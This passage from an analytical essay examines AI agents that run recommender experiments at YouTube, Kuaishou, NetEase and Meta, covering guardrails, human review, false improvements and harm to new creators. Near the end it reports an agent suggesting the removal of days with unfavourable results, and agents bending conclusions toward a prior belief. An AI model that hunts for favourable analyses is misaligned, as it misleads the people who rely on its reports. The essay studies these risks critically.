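An outcome left out of the formula can still affect the utility by changing something in the formula. For instance, if new sellers' losses reduced total sales, the utility would fall. In change B, however, other sellers gain more than new sellers lose, so total sales don't fall.

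A guardrail may not have its full effect, because the agent first multiplies every measured change by a confidence weight between 0 and 1. This keeps the agent from acting on chance results, but it also shrinks any harm that the test measures imprecisely. If a 4% fall in new sellers' sales has a confidence weight of 0.25, it counts as a 1% fall. Results for small sellers and creators tend to be noisy, so the formula would often discount harm to them.

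In its fifth round, the agent found a change that raised the value of sales by 4.829%, with an interval from 2.38% to 7.27%. Engineers had reached an increase of 2.679% after ten rounds. The agent was clearly faster, taking eight days compared with the engineers' 14, but the evidence that it found a better change is weaker. The intervals overlap widely, and the agent's figure is the best of five results, so it is probably partly due to luck.

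The four guardrails were watch time, live-stream sales, platform-wide sales and platform-wide orders. All four rose slightly, but every interval includes zero; the interval for live-stream sales is −0.43% to +2.05%. All are totals, so they could show a loss to sellers as a group but not a shift from small sellers to large ones. People check for system-level risks before a test, but do not change the agent's proposals or its judgement of their benefits.

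### Where people can stop a change

The systems differ in how much people decide and in what happens when a guardrail metric falls.

| System | What people do | What limits the agents |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Provide the idea and review the final metrics | Guardrails in the online agent's instructions |
| A/B Agent (Kuaishou) | Stop system-level risks before a test | Guardrail losses lower the score |
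| AgentX (Kuaishou) | Approve ideas, authorise rollouts and review exceptions | Severe harm blocks a change, and moderate harm goes to a person |
| AutoLR (NetEase) | Choose candidates for A/B tests and approve launches | Any guardrail failure rejects a candidate |
| CORAL (Meta) | Supervise changes to the live system | A fixed serving budget and limits on each change |

*AgentX* (Lao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial in which agents produced 374 ideas for Kuaishou's main feed and its local-services business. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached a live test and ten qualified for launch. The eight successful changes to the main feed raised time in the app by a total of 0.561%.

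By design, AgentX does not reject a change just because one metric falls. It combines several business objectives into one score, and each part of the business has its own guardrails. If a guardrail metric falls moderately, a person can still approve the change if the gain is large enough. That person can consider harm to creators, but only if the metric that triggered the review reflects it.

The review before testing rejected 268 ideas, mostly for practical reasons. About 65% needed a setting that another experiment was using. Only 1.2% were rejected because they were weak, might have no effect or might hurt a guardrail metric. The true share may be higher, because each idea was counted under only one reason and practical conflicts took priority.

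*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a stricter rule at DASHEN, a gaming-community app owned by the Chinese company NetEase. A candidate that fails any guardrail is rejected, however much it improves the main score. The agents work only with recorded data, so no viewer sees a change until an engineer selects it for an A/B test. A launch review then determines whether everyone gets it. For nine such reviews, the paper reports three metrics, all of viewers' consumption: the share of users who consume content, the time they spend and the number of valid views.

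The system in *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives people the least control in advance. An agent at Meta changes a live recommender every three days. In one video service, it decides how many candidates each retrieval source may contribute. Software keeps every change within a fixed serving budget. A person supervises, but Meta plans to gradually replace this supervision with automated guardrails. After several cycles, video-viewing sessions were up 0.16% and watch time 0.15%, at no extra serving cost.

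Three days is too short to observe most long-term effects. At the pace that Sigerson and colleagues report for social media, only about 7% of a change's eventual effect on daily users is visible after three days. The agent's memory covers three cycles, or nine days, by which point 19% is visible. The agent also moves capacity away from sources whose videos lead to few engaged views. If one of those sources specialised in new creators, the agent could cut it before their videos had time to find an audience. Azhar and colleagues don't list the sources, so this is only a possibility.

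### False improvements in AutoLR

An automated system can also accept a useless change because of a lucky measurement. AutoLR compares each candidate with the current version of the model. If the score rises by more than a threshold and no guardrail fails, the candidate becomes the new baseline, and later candidates build on it. A useless change can therefore become a permanent part of the baseline, and a series of such changes can look like steady improvement. Zhang and colleagues call this risk the "KEEP ratchet", after the system's name for the decision to accept a candidate.

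AutoLR has a feature that raises the threshold when repeated runs of the same model give very different scores, but it was off during the period Zhang and colleagues studied, so AutoLR could adopt a candidate after a single good run. Across 1,586 evaluations, the middle half of the measured changes in each feed spanned about 0.0012, slightly more than the 0.001 that the researchers use as a reference threshold. AutoLR adopted 3.8% of candidates in one feed and 5.0% in the other. Nobody knows how many of these were false improvements, because the researchers don't have enough repeated runs to measure the noise.

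*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example of how a single run can mislead. Suppose a change lowers the true score by one point, the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point, and the system accepts any measured gain. The system would accept this change about 16% of the time. In those cases, the error averages 1.53 points, so the one-point loss looks like a gain of about half a point on average.

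Zhang and colleagues recommend doing a second run before a candidate becomes the baseline, and leaving the baseline unchanged if the noise is unknown. They expect false improvements mainly to waste trials, because engineers decide what to test on viewers. A system that launched changes without human approval would not have this protection.

In the earlier selection model, the consistent harm to creators comes from selecting changes that really work. False improvements, which win their tests only by chance, have an expected side effect of zero, so they alone would not push creators in a consistent direction.

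### Choosing from more candidates

An agent that produces ten times as many candidates allows a company to be more selective. In the earlier illustration, a launch's expected effect on new creators' views was −0.6 times its expected true gain. If the company launches the candidate with the best test result,

expected true gain = c × T²/√(T² + S²) = c × 0.071%,

where T and S, the standard deviations of true effects and test errors, are both 0.1% as before, and c is the expected highest value among that many random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

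| Candidates per launch | c | Measured gain | True gain | Effect on new creators' views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | +0.22% | +0.11% | −0.065% |
| 100 | 2.51 | +0.35% | +0.18% | −0.11% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +0.46% | +0.23% | −0.14% |

Going from 10 candidates to 100 increases both the true gain and the harm by 63%, so a company that only wanted a fixed improvement would reach it in fewer launches and do no more harm than before.

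Companies are more likely to launch every change that works than only the best one, and then the number of launches matters more than how selective the company is. If a company divides 100 candidates into ten groups and launches the best of each, the total true gain is about 1.1% and new creators lose about 0.65% of their views, six times the loss from launching only the best of the 100.

Agents may also propose different kinds of changes than engineers did. A change that only speeds up training probably has little effect on which creators get views, while a new reward could have a large one. If the standard deviation of effects on new creators' views (H) doubled, the expected side effect would double too. The correlation between those effects and effects on the launch metric (r) could also shift, because the agents learn from their journal which changes raise the metrics. If taking views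 from new creators often raised the metrics, the agents would propose more changes that did so, unless the journal also recorded the lost views. The agents' changes could equally have a positive r, in which case more selection would help new creators.

### Whether agents could protect creators better

Agents could well detect harm that people miss, because a launch reviewer has time to look at only a few metrics and groups of users, while an agent can check hundreds for every test. The published evidence is encouraging but limited.

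In the best example, from AgentX, agents proposed ranking videos higher if people tended to share, save or replay them. In the first test, watch time per person rose by only 0.034%. The automated analysis also found small falls in usage among people aged 18 to 30 and in diversity metrics, including the number of interests per viewer. The agents then proposed a more limited version, which raised watch time by 0.071%. A rule based only on watch time would have ignored the fall in diversity. Lao and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for the small falls. They report that the user-experience guardrails were stable, but not whether diversity recovered.

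CORAL provides some evidence on subgroups. When Meta let the agent choose separate settings for different groups of viewers, sessions rose by 0.23% among new users with little viewing history. An overall average, which mostly reflects heavy users, could easily have hidden their needs.

Meta also has an agent that helps employees analyse A/B tests but leaves the launch decision to them. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that the agent returns results for an additional metric or subgroup in seconds. More than half of its 97 skills (sets of instructions for particular tasks) are for checking whether a result is trustworthy. When one metric looked strange, the agent found in ten minutes that the system was counting it twice on certain days, an investigation that would otherwise have taken a day.

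None of these examples involves harm to creators, and the same speed makes it easier to find favourable results that aren't real. In some sessions, Meta's agent suggested removing days with unfavourable results. Some employees asked it whether their change had a significant effect in *any* seven-day period. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents given a prior belief shifted their conclusions towards it, even when they weren't asked for a particular result. Agents sometimes refuse to search for a favourable analysis, but *Inference after coding agents* (2026) argues that this caution provides no statistical guarantee. It proposes rerunning the agent on subsets of the data to see whether it tends to select an analysis because the result looks good. Meta now audits sessions to detect searches for favourable results, and Daley and colleagues recommend basing launch decisions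 on metrics and criteria chosen before the test.

Checking more outcomes also produces more false alarms. Suppose an agent checks 50 metrics in each of 20 equal groups of viewers, which makes 1,000 comparisons. Even if the change is harmless, about 25 comparisons will show a significant fall by chance. With a strict correction for this, an effect would have to be about 1.75 times as large to have the same 80% chance of detection. Each group also has only a twentieth of the viewers, so its estimates are about 4.5 times as noisy. With both the correction and the smaller groups, the smallest harm the agent could reliably detect in one group is about eight times as large as the smallest it could detect using a single metric across all viewers.

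False alarms matter less if the company can repeat the test. The agent could check every result in the first test, then recheck only the 25 suspicious ones in a second test. On average, fewer than one false alarm would remain. Agents are therefore most useful for finding large harms to small groups.

But more analysis does not help with outcomes that a test cannot measure. A viewer-split test, for example, cannot measure how creators respond to losing viewers. A two-sided split could, but with 5% of viewers and creators in each arm, a platform can run only ten two-arm tests at once. If each test lasts a month, that is ten a month, while YouTube's agents run about 400 experiments a month. A company could instead put a whole month's launches into one two-sided split, which would show their combined effect on uploads but not which launch was responsible.
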